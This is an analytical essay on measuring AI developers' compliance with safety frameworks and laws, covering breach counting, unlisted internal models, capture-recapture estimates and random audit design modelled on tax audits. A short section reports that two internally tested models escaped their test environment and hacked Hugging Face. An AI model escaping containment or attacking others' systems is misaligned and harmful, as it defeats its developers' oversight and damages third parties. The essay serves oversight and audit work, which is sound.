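In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. The framework commits the company to assessing each new model on four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning each risk a tier from one to three, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentions the tiers.

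The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. OpenAI had tested the models under the older framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those tests can't fully replace the missing tiers.

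This accusation is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because the promise covers every new model, so OpenAI can't argue that these models were too weak to count. It's not entirely clear what OpenAI promised, though. If it promised to publish the tiers, leaving them out is a breach that anyone can verify. If it promised only to assign them, it could have done so privately, and an assessor would need to see its records to check.

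The number of breaches depends heavily on what is counted. Counting each missing tier gives twelve, because three releases were each missing four. Counting releases gives three, or two if the preview and full version of GPT-5.6 are treated as one model. Someone could also argue for counting one breach, because OpenAI made a single decision to rely on its older framework and repeated it. SB 53 sets its maximum penalty per violation, so the choice of unit affects fines as well as statistics.

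### The escape from a test environment in July

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

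The main criticism was of the law, rather than of OpenAI for failing to report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed bill before it, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reported that OpenAI also wanted changes and had asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

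The state's conclusion is easy to understand if nobody was hurt, since the law's loss-of-control category requires a death or injury. It is harder to judge from outside whether the incident fell under the category for models that deceive their developer. An assessor with the test logs might agree with the state, but could show why.

A non-compliance rate should exclude an incident outside the reporting rule from both the count of breaches and the count of cases subject to the duty. Counting it as a breach would confuse harm with lawbreaking, and counting it as compliance would give OpenAI credit for obeying a rule that didn't apply. The incident might still have breached another promise, such as one in OpenAI's framework about containing models during tests, but compliance with that promise should be counted separately.

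### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had, as a company, crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a day after judging that its newest model had not. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic's policy allows the threshold to be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. For the second, it must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

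In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the decision about the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he pointed out that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate is quite uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the overall acceleration in capabilities as roughly 1.3 to 3, with AI probably responsible for most of it.

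Zinner answers that Anthropic's two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR (2026) gives this some support. It tested Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, based on sending the model requests through its API and on some information from Anthropic. But a count of models that had crossed the threshold would be zero even though Anthropic itself had announced a crossing, so the unit for this threshold has to be the company over a period of time.

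It is also unclear when the crossing happened. In its public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that exceeding two "seems plausible", and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

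Even an assessor with extensive access can therefore be unsure. A yes-or-no verdict would hide this uncertainty, so it would be better to ask assessors for probabilities and add them up. If an assessor gave each of ten models a 30% chance of having crossed, those models would add three to the expected number of undeclared crossings.

Treating an undeclared crossing of this threshold as a breach raises another problem. Zinner describes the measures that Anthropic plans to take at the threshold, such as recording critical AI development work and looking for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic's policy separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The formula for the non-compliance rate assumes that crossing a threshold triggers a firm duty. Where it triggers only a recommendation, an outsider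 can record the crossing but can't count it as a breach.

### Three kinds of shortfall

An outsider can undercount breaches because a developer leaves a model off its list, doesn't declare that a model has crossed a threshold, or doesn't meet its duties for a model it has declared. Each failure calls for different evidence. Tax authorities similarly distinguish between people who file no return, people who understate what they owe, and people who don't pay what they have declared.

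Anthropic's August report supplied possible examples of two of these. It disclosed Model 2, an internal model that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Model 2 had apparently been unlisted until then. Being unlisted is not itself a breach, because a developer may take every promised precaution with a model it never announces, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

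The same report revealed that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. If Anthropic's safeguards were supposed to cover contractors, this was an unmet duty. Anyone scoring Anthropic from public documents during those months would have seen a declared model with published safeguards and marked the company compliant.

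Undeclared crossings are harder to illustrate, because confirming one requires an assessor to have been able to examine a model that the developer didn't declare. Anthropic's July models are a possible example, but a weak one, because most of the researchers leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

An unlisted model may also have crossed a threshold. The formula counts such a model only among the undeclared crossings, *c*, because counting it again as unlisted would inflate the total. Unlisted models that crossed no threshold affect how well an outsider can estimate *c*, but they don't count as breaches.

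### Precautionary declarations

A declaration doesn't prove that a model has crossed a threshold, because a developer may make one as a precaution, applying the safeguards without having established that the model needs them. OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

Anthropic had a similar doubt but made the opposite choice. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of its higher biological threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, and it did not declare the model above that threshold. Either choice may be reasonable. But a developer that declares whenever it is unsure will have more declared models than one that waits for firmer evidence, even if their models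 are equally capable.

Precautionary declarations can make declared models outnumber true crossings. Write *T* for the number of models that have truly crossed a threshold, and *p* for the number of declared models that have not. As before, *d* is the number of declared models and *c* the number of undeclared crossings. Then

*T* = *d* − *p* + *c*

If *p* is larger than *c*, there are more declared models than true crossings. Even when it isn't, estimating *T* by some other method and subtracting *d* undercounts the undeclared crossings if *d* includes precautionary declarations. In the invented example, suppose that 6 of the 30 declared models were precautionary and that there are 10 undeclared crossings. The true number of crossings is then 24 + 10 = 34. Subtracting the 30 declared models leaves 4, which misses 6 of the 10 undeclared crossings.

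It is also debatable whether a precautionary model belongs in the non-compliance rate. An assessor would find that the model had not crossed the threshold, so the duty never applied. But the developer chose to treat the model as covered, and users and regulators may rely on the safeguards it announced. The formula includes precautionary models, which is more practical because outsiders usually can't tell which declarations were merely cautious.

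Whether to include the 6 precautionary models matters less than the other decisions here. Leaving them out would raise the example's 33% to 38% (13 in 34) if none of them had an unmet duty, or lower it to 29% (10 in 34) if all 3 unmet duties were among them.

### A coding rule for ambiguous text

Researchers who compile a compliance record need to treat unclear promises consistently. A short rule could work as follows:

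1. Use the text in force on the date of the release, internal use or incident. A later clarification applies only to later cases.
2. Have two people with no stake in the outcome read the text separately, without seeing the developer's explanation or the accusation. If they agree on what it requires, use that reading.
3. If they disagree, code the case as disputed. If they agree on the meaning but the facts are not public, code it as unknown.
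4. Calculate the rate once with every disputed case as compliant and once with every disputed case as a breach, and publish both. Report the number of unknown cases separately.

Under the second step, neither a developer's claim that a rule is ambiguous nor a critic's claim that it is clear is enough to decide the case. The coding of GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore not rest on the critics' view alone or on OpenAI's account of what it had meant. If both readers concluded that a High rating alone triggered the safeguards, the case would be coded as a breach. If they agreed that the duty also depended on long-range autonomy, it would be coded as unknown, because OpenAI had no robust test for that autonomy.

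In the invented example, suppose the readers disagree about the two cases the developers contest. The breach rate among declared models is then between 1 in 30 and 3 in 30, or 3% to 10%. This range reflects only the unclear wording and doesn't account for any undeclared crossings.

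## Listing the models that could be in scope, including undisclosed ones

To look for undeclared crossings, an assessor first needs a list of the models that exist. Results from a random sample apply only to the models on that list. If the list has 92 entries and developers actually have 100 models, the assessor learns nothing about the other 8, even from a perfect audit. Those 8 may well be worse than the rest, because a developer with something to hide has a reason to keep a model off the list.

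A model list should include any model that could plausibly have crossed a threshold. An unnecessary entry wastes some of the assessor's time, but auditing the listed models better can't make up for leaving a model out.

### Released models

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public database of more than 3,000 AI models. In mid-2025 its researchers searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They checked recent releases from companies known to have enough chips, the top of the benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. They found 33 models above the level and another 22 that they believed were below it but couldn't rule out.

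A cautious list would include all 55. The doubt arises mostly because many developers don't say how much computing power they used. When a developer published enough details, such as the sizes of the model and its training data, Epoch AI could calculate the number of operations. Otherwise it often inferred the number from benchmark scores. When the researchers tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They roughly estimated that Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

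That count is more than a year old, and the number has surely grown. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. If this projection is roughly right, a small team could check a state's list of released models by hand.

The projection covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or state of the art. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models trained with more than 10^23 operations but classed only 156 as notable. Smaller models matter because a specialized model trained on biological data might cross a capability threshold with far less than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's separate dataset of biology models could supply some of the models the projection leaves out.

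The EU should eventually have an official list. The AI Act's notification rules (European Commission, *Article 52*) give a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches 10^25 operations, or once the provider knows that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It can add a model that no provider has reported only if it learns about the model some other way.

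### Versions, updates and internal models

Anyone compiling a list needs a rule for what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts training runs. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so Epoch AI treats the two as one model. This keeps many minor variants out of the count. But R1 could reason through problems that V3 couldn't, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some variants could be significant in their own right.

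For compliance purposes, it would be better to group versions under their base model and give a version its own entry when it might be more capable than the last one assessed. More training, a new reasoning mode or access to new tools could make a version more capable, but a change in price or tone wouldn't. Each version has to be compared with the last one assessed rather than the one just before it. Otherwise a developer could make ten small improvements in a row, none large enough for a new entry, and end up with a very different model under the old name.

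Outsiders also fine-tune models whose weights are public, producing too many versions to list. Most of these developers have made no safety commitments and fall under no safety law, so their versions can be left off the list. A version belongs on the list if its developer has its own safety framework or legal safety duties.

Internal models are the hardest to list. Epoch AI leaves out models that nobody has publicly revealed. In 2025 it thought the largest models were likely to be publicly known, though sometimes only well after training. That assumption is less safe now, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing, and Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2. Even a short delay matters. If staff use a model for four months before release, it is missing from the public record during the months when duties about internal use apply.

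The EU's official list may also omit unreleased models. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It describes as open to interpretation whether the Act's duties apply to a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release.

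Estimating all the computing power a company used and subtracting what its released models needed doesn't reveal whether it has internal models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows why. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of that went on the final training runs of released models. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research as well as unreleased models, so OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion could have gone on thousands of small experiments or on several large secret models.

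### How tax authorities count people who never file

Tax authorities have dealt with this problem for decades. Some people who owe tax, whom economists call "ghosts", never file a return, so the authority has nothing to audit. Like a missing AI disclosure, a missing return doesn't prove noncompliance, because many people earn too little to have to file.

*Searching for Ghosts* (Erard and Ho, 1999) uses data from an unusually thorough American search for people who had not filed required tax returns. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, compared its records for 1988 with the Social Security Administration's list of everyone with a valid number. It found 83 million people with no return and drew a random sample of about 23,000, taking more from some groups than from others. Its agents then tried to find each person, using old returns and any reports of income from employers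 or banks. They located 18,689, interviewed or visited them, and determined that 4,563 should have filed.

The agents never found the other 4,597 people in the sample. Because of how the IRS had drawn the sample, these people represented about 43% of the 83 million, so Erard and Ho couldn't ignore them. They estimated how likely the agents were to find a person based on characteristics such as being over 65, having filed the year before or appearing in a bank's or employer's reports. They then gave more weight to ghosts who had been hard to find. If people of a certain kind had a 50% chance of being located, each ghost of that kind counted twice, once for themselves and once for a similar person the agents had missed. This gave an estimate of 7.9 million required returns that people didn't file, equal to about 7% of the number the IRS received.

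The method depends on the missed ghosts resembling found ghosts with the same characteristics. This may not hold, because Erard and Ho found that people who were easier to locate were more likely to file, even after controlling for measured characteristics. If AI developers behave similarly, the models that are hardest to find will also be the most likely to have unmet duties.

Having filed a tax return the previous year also raised an average person's chance of filing by about 34 percentage points, and the IRS has a programme that looks for people who filed one year and then stopped. A watchdog could look for similar breaks among developers. If a company has released a model every few months and then stops, while its use of computing power keeps growing, the watchdog would have reason to ask what it is training.

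The IRS estimates non-filing by individuals by adding up the income that employers, banks and others reported for people who didn't file on time, and filling in their family circumstances from census data (*Tax Gap Projections Methodology*, 2024). It has no reliable method for corporations, probably because the states keep separate company registers, many registered companies are dormant, and American businesses generally don't have to report what they pay to corporations. The IRS therefore lacks a good list of the companies that should file and an independent record of their income.

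The IRS has also been unable to estimate how many estates owe estate tax but never file. It tried to use death rates and surveys of older people's wealth, but after the filing threshold rose, the data could no longer support an estimate, presumably because the surveys included too few people above the new threshold.

Internal AI models are more like corporations and large estates than individual taxpayers. Nobody assigns each new model a number, as the Social Security Administration does for people, and very few models are powerful enough to matter.

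### Who could report on AI developers

Compliance is also much better where third parties report. Americans misreport about 1% of income that third parties substantially report, and about 55% of income with little or no such reporting, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. The first figure covers mostly wages, and the second includes income from self-employment, such as that of plumbers and social media influencers.

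The two groups differ in more than reporting, because employers also withhold tax from wages before workers receive them. For income that third parties report but don't withhold tax from, the IRS estimates misreporting at 6%. Self-employed people can also take cash and exaggerate their expenses, so a new reporting rule might not lower their misreporting from 55% to 6%. But the gap is so large that reporting very probably explains a good part of it, especially since taxpayers know that the IRS receives the same figures.

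The closest AI equivalent to an employer's wage report would be a report from a cloud provider. The provider's bills show how many chips each customer rented and for how long, so a regulator could work out the largest model each customer could have trained. MiniMax rents all the computing power it uses for research, and Z.ai apparently rents most of its own, so their providers could report on them now if a law required it. The equivalent of tax withholding would be a rule barring providers from starting a very large training run until the customer has registered the model.

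Such a law could cover much of the world's AI computing power with few reports. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of it, by Epoch AI's estimate. But Google and Meta also train leading models in their own data centres, so a report from either company on its own training would be another self-report.

Outsiders have to rely on cruder evidence for companies that own their chips. Epoch AI tracks large data centres from satellite images and building permits. Since September 2026 it has also published estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use. This evidence can show that a company could have trained another large model, but not that it did.

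Outside evaluators such as METR and government institutes test some models before release, so their records contain names, dates and evidence of capabilities. But developers choose which models to send them and often require confidentiality. A legislature could require evaluators to tell the regulator, in confidence, which models they have tested, without handing over the results.

Staff know about models that developers never share outside the company. California's law protects certain employees who report problems. In the EU, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Mätzler describes both in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Staff reports need careful handling because a developer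 may use several code names for one model or one for a whole series.

A regulator can also ask developers which models they have. On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. Martino Lena (2026) warns in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office is enforcing rules whose key terms, including "frontier", partly follow the providers' own criteria. If the Office asks for a list of "frontier models", each company can decide what to leave out. It would do better to ask for every set of weights that took more than a stated number of operations to train, whatever the company calls it and whether or not anyone outside the company has used it.

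### Estimating the models on neither list

Even after this search, some internal models will probably be missing. Capture-recapture can estimate how many. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

Two lists of models can replace the two catches. In the invented example, developers have released 71 models. Staff reports identify 12 internal models. Computing records identify 15, including 6, or half, of the 12 in the staff reports. If the computing records also include half of all internal models, there are about 30 internal models.

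That simple calculation tends to come out wrong when the numbers are small, so statisticians usually prefer the Chapman formula. Write *s* for the number of models in staff reports, *r* for the number in computing records and *m* for the number in both. Then

estimated internal models = (*s* + 1)(*r* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

With the example's figures, this is (13 × 16 / 7) − 1, or about 29. The two lists together contain 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 different models, so about 8 are on neither list. Adding the 71 released models gives a total of about 100, of which outsiders know 92.

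An estimate from such short lists is very uncertain. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 5, so a 95% range for the number of internal models is about 18 to 39. At least 21 exist, so between 0 and 18 models could be unlisted. For simplicity, the invented example assumes the true number of unlisted models is 8.

The formula also gives only a count. An assessor can't examine the 8 models or include them in a sample, because nobody outside the companies knows which models they are.

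### When the two lists are not independent

The estimate of 8 could be off by chance, but the main problem is that the Chapman formula assumes a model in the staff reports is as likely as any other to appear in the computing records. The estimate comes out too low if models on one list are more likely to be on the other, because the overlap is then too large, and too high if they are less likely.

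Large models could easily cause the first error, because more employees work on them and they leave a bigger trace in computing records. Suppose there are 40 internal models, 20 large and 20 small, and both lists are much more likely to include the large ones.

| Invented case | True number | In staff reports | In computing records | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | 20 | 10 | 11 | 5.5 |
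| Small models | 20 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| All internal models | 40 | 12 | 15 | 5.9 |

Within each size group, the lists are independent. For example, staff report half of the large models, so about half of the 11 large models in the computing records should also be in the staff reports. But the totals are almost the same as in the original example, so an outsider would again estimate 29 internal models, 8 of them unlisted, when 19 would actually be unlisted, most of them small. An outsider who knew each model's size could make a separate estimate for each group, but the estimate for small models would be very rough because so few of them are on the lists.

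A well-meaning investigator can cause the same error. Suppose a regulator takes 4 models that only staff had reported and obtains the records on them from a cloud provider. The computing records then grow from 15 models to 19, and the overlap grows from 6 to 10. The estimate falls to about 23 internal models, and the estimated number of unlisted ones drops from 8 to 2, although nobody has discovered any new models. Investigators should therefore compile the two lists separately and compare them only when both are finished.

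The opposite error, an overestimate, occurs when the lists mostly cover different companies. Suppose there are 24 internal models, half at companies that rent their chips and half at companies that own them. Cloud records show 11 of the 12 models at the renters, and records for the owners show 4 of their 12. If staff report 3 models at the renters and 9 at the owners, the lists again contain 12 and 15 models, with an expected overlap of about 6. The estimate would still be 29, although only 24 models exist and only 3 of them are unlisted.

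Failed matches also push the estimate up. Staff may know a model by a code name while the cloud provider lists it as a numbered job. If an outsider misses 2 of the 6 shared models, the overlap falls to 4 and the estimate rises to about 41. Computing records may also include experiments that never became usable models, which lengthen the list without adding to the overlap. Judging by Denain and Wu's figures, there would be many such experiments.

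As long as the matching is careful, the lists seem more likely to produce underestimates than overestimates for AI developers. A secretive company will probably discourage its staff from talking and keep its computing in-house, so its models will tend to be missing from both lists. An outsider could check for this with a third list, such as evaluators' records, by seeing whether the tested models that appear in staff reports are also unusually likely to appear in the computing records. But evaluators see only what developers send them. If a handful of trusted employees train a model on the company's own chips and never show it to anyone else, it could be missing from all three lists, and the estimate would not account for it.

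## Designing a random audit and reading its result

If an assessor can't examine every model on a list, picking the most suspicious ones would probably catch the most breaches. But to estimate how common breaches are across the whole list, the assessor needs a random audit, which selects models by chance.

### Why chance selection works

Suppose a lottery picks 20 of the 62 undeclared models that outsiders know of in the invented example. Each model has the same chance of being picked, however dangerous it is and however secretive its developer. The share of crossings in the sample will therefore tend to be close to the share among all 62, and the assessor can calculate how far off it is likely to be. This works whatever the developers' reasons for not declaring a model. Erard and Ho, by contrast, had to assume that the non-filers the IRS never found resembled the ones it did find.

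Every model on the list must have some chance of selection, and the assessor must know that chance. The chances can differ between models, as long as the assessor corrects for the differences. The 8 unlisted models have no chance of selection, so the result doesn't cover them.

A lottery also helps auditors avoid what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "portfolio blindness". An auditor with this problem might find that a company's flagship product is well controlled and assume the same of its internal research models, partner previews and customized versions. When the lottery covers the whole list of systems, the developer can't steer the auditor towards the best-controlled one.

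### Strata, probabilities and weights

The longest-running precedent comes from tax. Under its National Research Program, the IRS audits a random sample of individual tax returns to estimate noncompliance among all filers. According to GAO, the IRS traditionally sorted returns into groups, called strata, by features such as reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, then drew returns at random within each group. Stratifying ensures that a small but important group appears in the sample, and lets auditors examine a larger share of that group than of the others.

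Auditors should first divide AI models into declared and undeclared ones, because they check declared models for unmet duties and undeclared models for threshold crossings. They could then divide the undeclared models by training compute, by how close the developer's own test scores came to the threshold, or by whether the model is only for internal use. They can base these divisions only on information they had before drawing the sample.

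Next, the assessor sets the chance of selection in each stratum and weights the results to match. Write *π* for a model's chance of selection. Each audited model then stands for 1/*π* models on the list, and

estimated crossings = the sum of 1/*π* over the audited models that had crossed

If auditors pick 20 of 62 models with equal chances, each audited model has a weight of 3.1, the number of models it represents. Weights matter more when the chances differ. Suppose auditors randomly pick 15 of the 22 large models and 5 of the 40 smaller ones. Each audited large model then represents about 1.5 models, and each audited smaller one represents 8. If they find three crossings, all among the large models, the weighted estimate for the whole list is 4.4 crossings. Applying the raw rate of 3 in 20 to all 62 models would give 9.3, more than double.

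This example also shows the danger of sampling too few models from a group that seems safe. Even if all 5 of the smaller models sampled passed, as many as 17 of the 40 could have crossed a threshold. If 17 had, a random sample of 5 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

The IRS audited a sample of about 45,000 returns for 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, when it combined three years of data for each estimate. The sample fell to 3,400 in 2016 because of declining resources, and in May 2024 officials expected future samples of about 4,000 a year. The smaller samples also provide less detail about people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, because they include fewer than 500 of these returns a year, down from more than 2,500. An AI regulator could also combine several years of audits, though developers' behaviour may change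 faster than taxpayers'.

Since 2019 the IRS has used AI models to help choose which tax returns to audit. In most years it selects 1,500 from a draw in which every return has a chance, and another 2,500 from returns likely to produce a large tax change. GAO found that the finalized documents lacked the detail an analyst would need to run the selection independently. An AI regulator should document its selection method in that detail, because nobody can weight the audit results correctly without knowing how the cases were selected.

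*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which the Danish tax authority took a stratified sample of over 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The unaudited half served as a comparison group for studying how audits change behaviour. As in the United States, evasion was concentrated in income that no third party had reported.

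Safety regulators also use random selection. American employers must test a random share of their truck and bus drivers for drugs each year, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration uses the results to estimate the share of drivers across the industry who would test positive. When that share reaches 1%, the agency raises the required testing from 25% of driver positions a year to 50%, as it did in 2020. An AI regulator could begin with a small sample and enlarge it if auditors found many breaches.

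### Keeping the draw secret

A developer that knows which models auditors will examine can fix those and neglect the others. The regulator should therefore finalize the list of models before drawing a sample from it, and wait as long as possible before telling developers which models it drew.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) develop such a procedure for a different kind of audit. In a comprehension audit, researchers at an AI company explain a piece of AI-assisted work to auditors, without help from AI, to show that they understand it. The auditors prepare without telling the researchers, and must then give too little notice of the meeting for anyone to make up for a lack of understanding. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the auditors grade the work "Unable to Assess" and it goes on hold.

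Short notice is less effective for model audits, because a developer might switch on a missing safeguard in an afternoon. A regulator could address this by requiring developers to preserve the weights, test results and safeguard logs of every listed model. Auditors could then check what was in place before the draw.

The regulator should make the draw, because the developer, or an auditor the developer pays, might be tempted to draw again after an awkward result. The regulator can show that it hasn't cheated by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its random numbers beforehand and revealing the numbers once the audits are over.

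If a developer refuses an audit, the auditors shouldn't substitute a more cooperative company's model, because the models that developers refuse to show may well be the worst. If auditors draw 20 models, find that 3 crossed and can't assess 2 of the others, they should report that between 3 and 5 of the 20 crossed. Auditors also shouldn't drop a model because it looks harmless. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors cancel some audits after preparation, but never a randomly selected one.

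### Reading the result

In the invented example, auditors examine 20 of the 62 known undeclared models and find that 3 have crossed a threshold. That is 15%, so the best estimate is that about 9 of the 62 have crossed one.

To work out the margin of error, auditors can consider each possible number of crossings among the 62 models, *K*, and calculate the chance that a random sample of 20 would contain exactly *x* of them:

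P(*x*) = C(*K*, *x*) × C(62 − *K*, 20 − *x*) / C(62, 20)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For a 95% interval, auditors rule out any *K* for which the chance of a result at least as low as theirs, or the chance of one at least as high, is less than 2.5%. If 22 models had crossed, the chance of finding 3 or fewer in the sample would be 1.8%, so auditors rule out 22. With 21 crossings the chance is 2.7%, so they can't rule out 21. There must be at least 3 crossings because the auditors found 3. The interval is therefore 3 to 21 models, or 5% to 34%.

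This is a wide range, but before the audit the number could have been from 0 to 62. The formula is exact for a random draw from a list of this size. A standard formula that does not account for the size of the list would give a slightly wider range, about 2 to 23.

If the auditors had found no crossings, up to 7 of the 62 models could still have crossed, at the 95% confidence level. A random sample of 20 would miss all the crossings 5.5% of the time if there were 7, and 3.5% of the time if there were 8. Developers would probably still announce that an independent audit had found full compliance.

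The auditors examine 10 of the 30 declared models and find unmet duties for 2. Each audited model represents 3 declared models, so the estimate is that 6 of the 30 have unmet duties, with a 95% interval of 2 to 15. Outsiders had already found unmet duties for 3 models in the public record, so the true number is at least 3 and could be as high as 15.

Both intervals allow only for the luck of the draw. They assume that auditors recognize every breach they examine, which is optimistic.

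### How many audits are enough

The answer depends on whether the regulator wants to discover that a problem exists or measure how large it is. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| True failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

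These figures come from a formula. If a share *f* of cases are failures, the chance that *n* audits find at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. This assumes that failures are independent and that the supply of cases is practically unlimited. A short list requires fewer audits, because each audit uses up part of the list. If 6 of the 62 undeclared models had crossed, which is close to 10%, auditors would need 19 audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one and 32 for a 99% chance. The formula gives 22 and 44 for a 10% share.

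Measuring the failure rate takes more audits than detecting a failure. If the rate is 25%, seventeen audits are almost certain to turn up a failure, but they are too few to reliably distinguish that rate from 15%. In the invented example, 20 audits left a range of 3 to 21 crossings. If the auditors examined 40 models and found 6 crossings, the estimate would again be 15%, but the range would shrink to between 6 and 15. Doubling the number of audits halves the width of the range here because the auditors would be examining nearly two thirds of the list. With a very long list, such as American tax returns, they would need about four times as many audits to halve it.

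If breaches are rare, random audits are an inefficient way to catch them. Bodkin and colleagues recommend relying on warning signs as well. A regulator could split its budget between random and targeted audits, as the IRS does, but it should report the two sets of results separately.

### A small number of developers

A few companies make most of the models that matter, and models from the same company tend to resemble each other. The same staff test them under the same framework, so a developer that misjudges one model may well misjudge the next for the same reason.

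Resemblance matters most when auditors draw companies first and models second. They might prefer to do this because getting to know a company takes time. Suppose the 62 undeclared models come from 20 developers, and auditors draw 10 developers at random and then 2 models from each. Write *m* for the number of models per developer and *ρ* for the correlation between results from the same developer. A correlation of 0 means that one model's result says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that both always have the same result. For *n* audits,

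effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 audits carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. If the auditors instead examined 4 models at each of 5 developers, the 20 audits would carry only as much information as 8 independent ones.

The interval of 3 to 21 doesn't have this problem, because its lottery picked individual models from the whole list. But it covers only this year's models. One large developer could change its policy next year and alter the result for a dozen models at once.

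It may be better to audit every developer and randomly select only what to examine within each one. No company then avoids an audit by chance, and differences between companies no longer add to the sampling error. In the example, auditors could examine one model at each of the 20 developers, or more at those with many models. The results would still need to be weighted, since one audited model from a company with ten undeclared models represents all ten.

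Auditors could sample scope decisions instead of models. A developer makes far more scope decisions than models, because it also has to decide whether its commitments cover updates and incidents. If developers had to log each decision and the reasons for it, auditors could draw 20 entries at each company and check the reasoning and evidence. But a developer could leave out any decision it never formally made.

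A sample with so few models from each developer can support an estimate for the industry but not a ranking of developers. If auditors examine 2 of a developer's 6 undeclared models and find nothing wrong, the other 4 could still all have crossed the threshold.

### What auditors need to see

To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, auditors need to test it without its safeguards and have enough time and skill to draw out its full abilities. They need records and staff interviews to judge whether a developer has met its duties. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much access auditors have and how confident they can be in their conclusions.

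| Level | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
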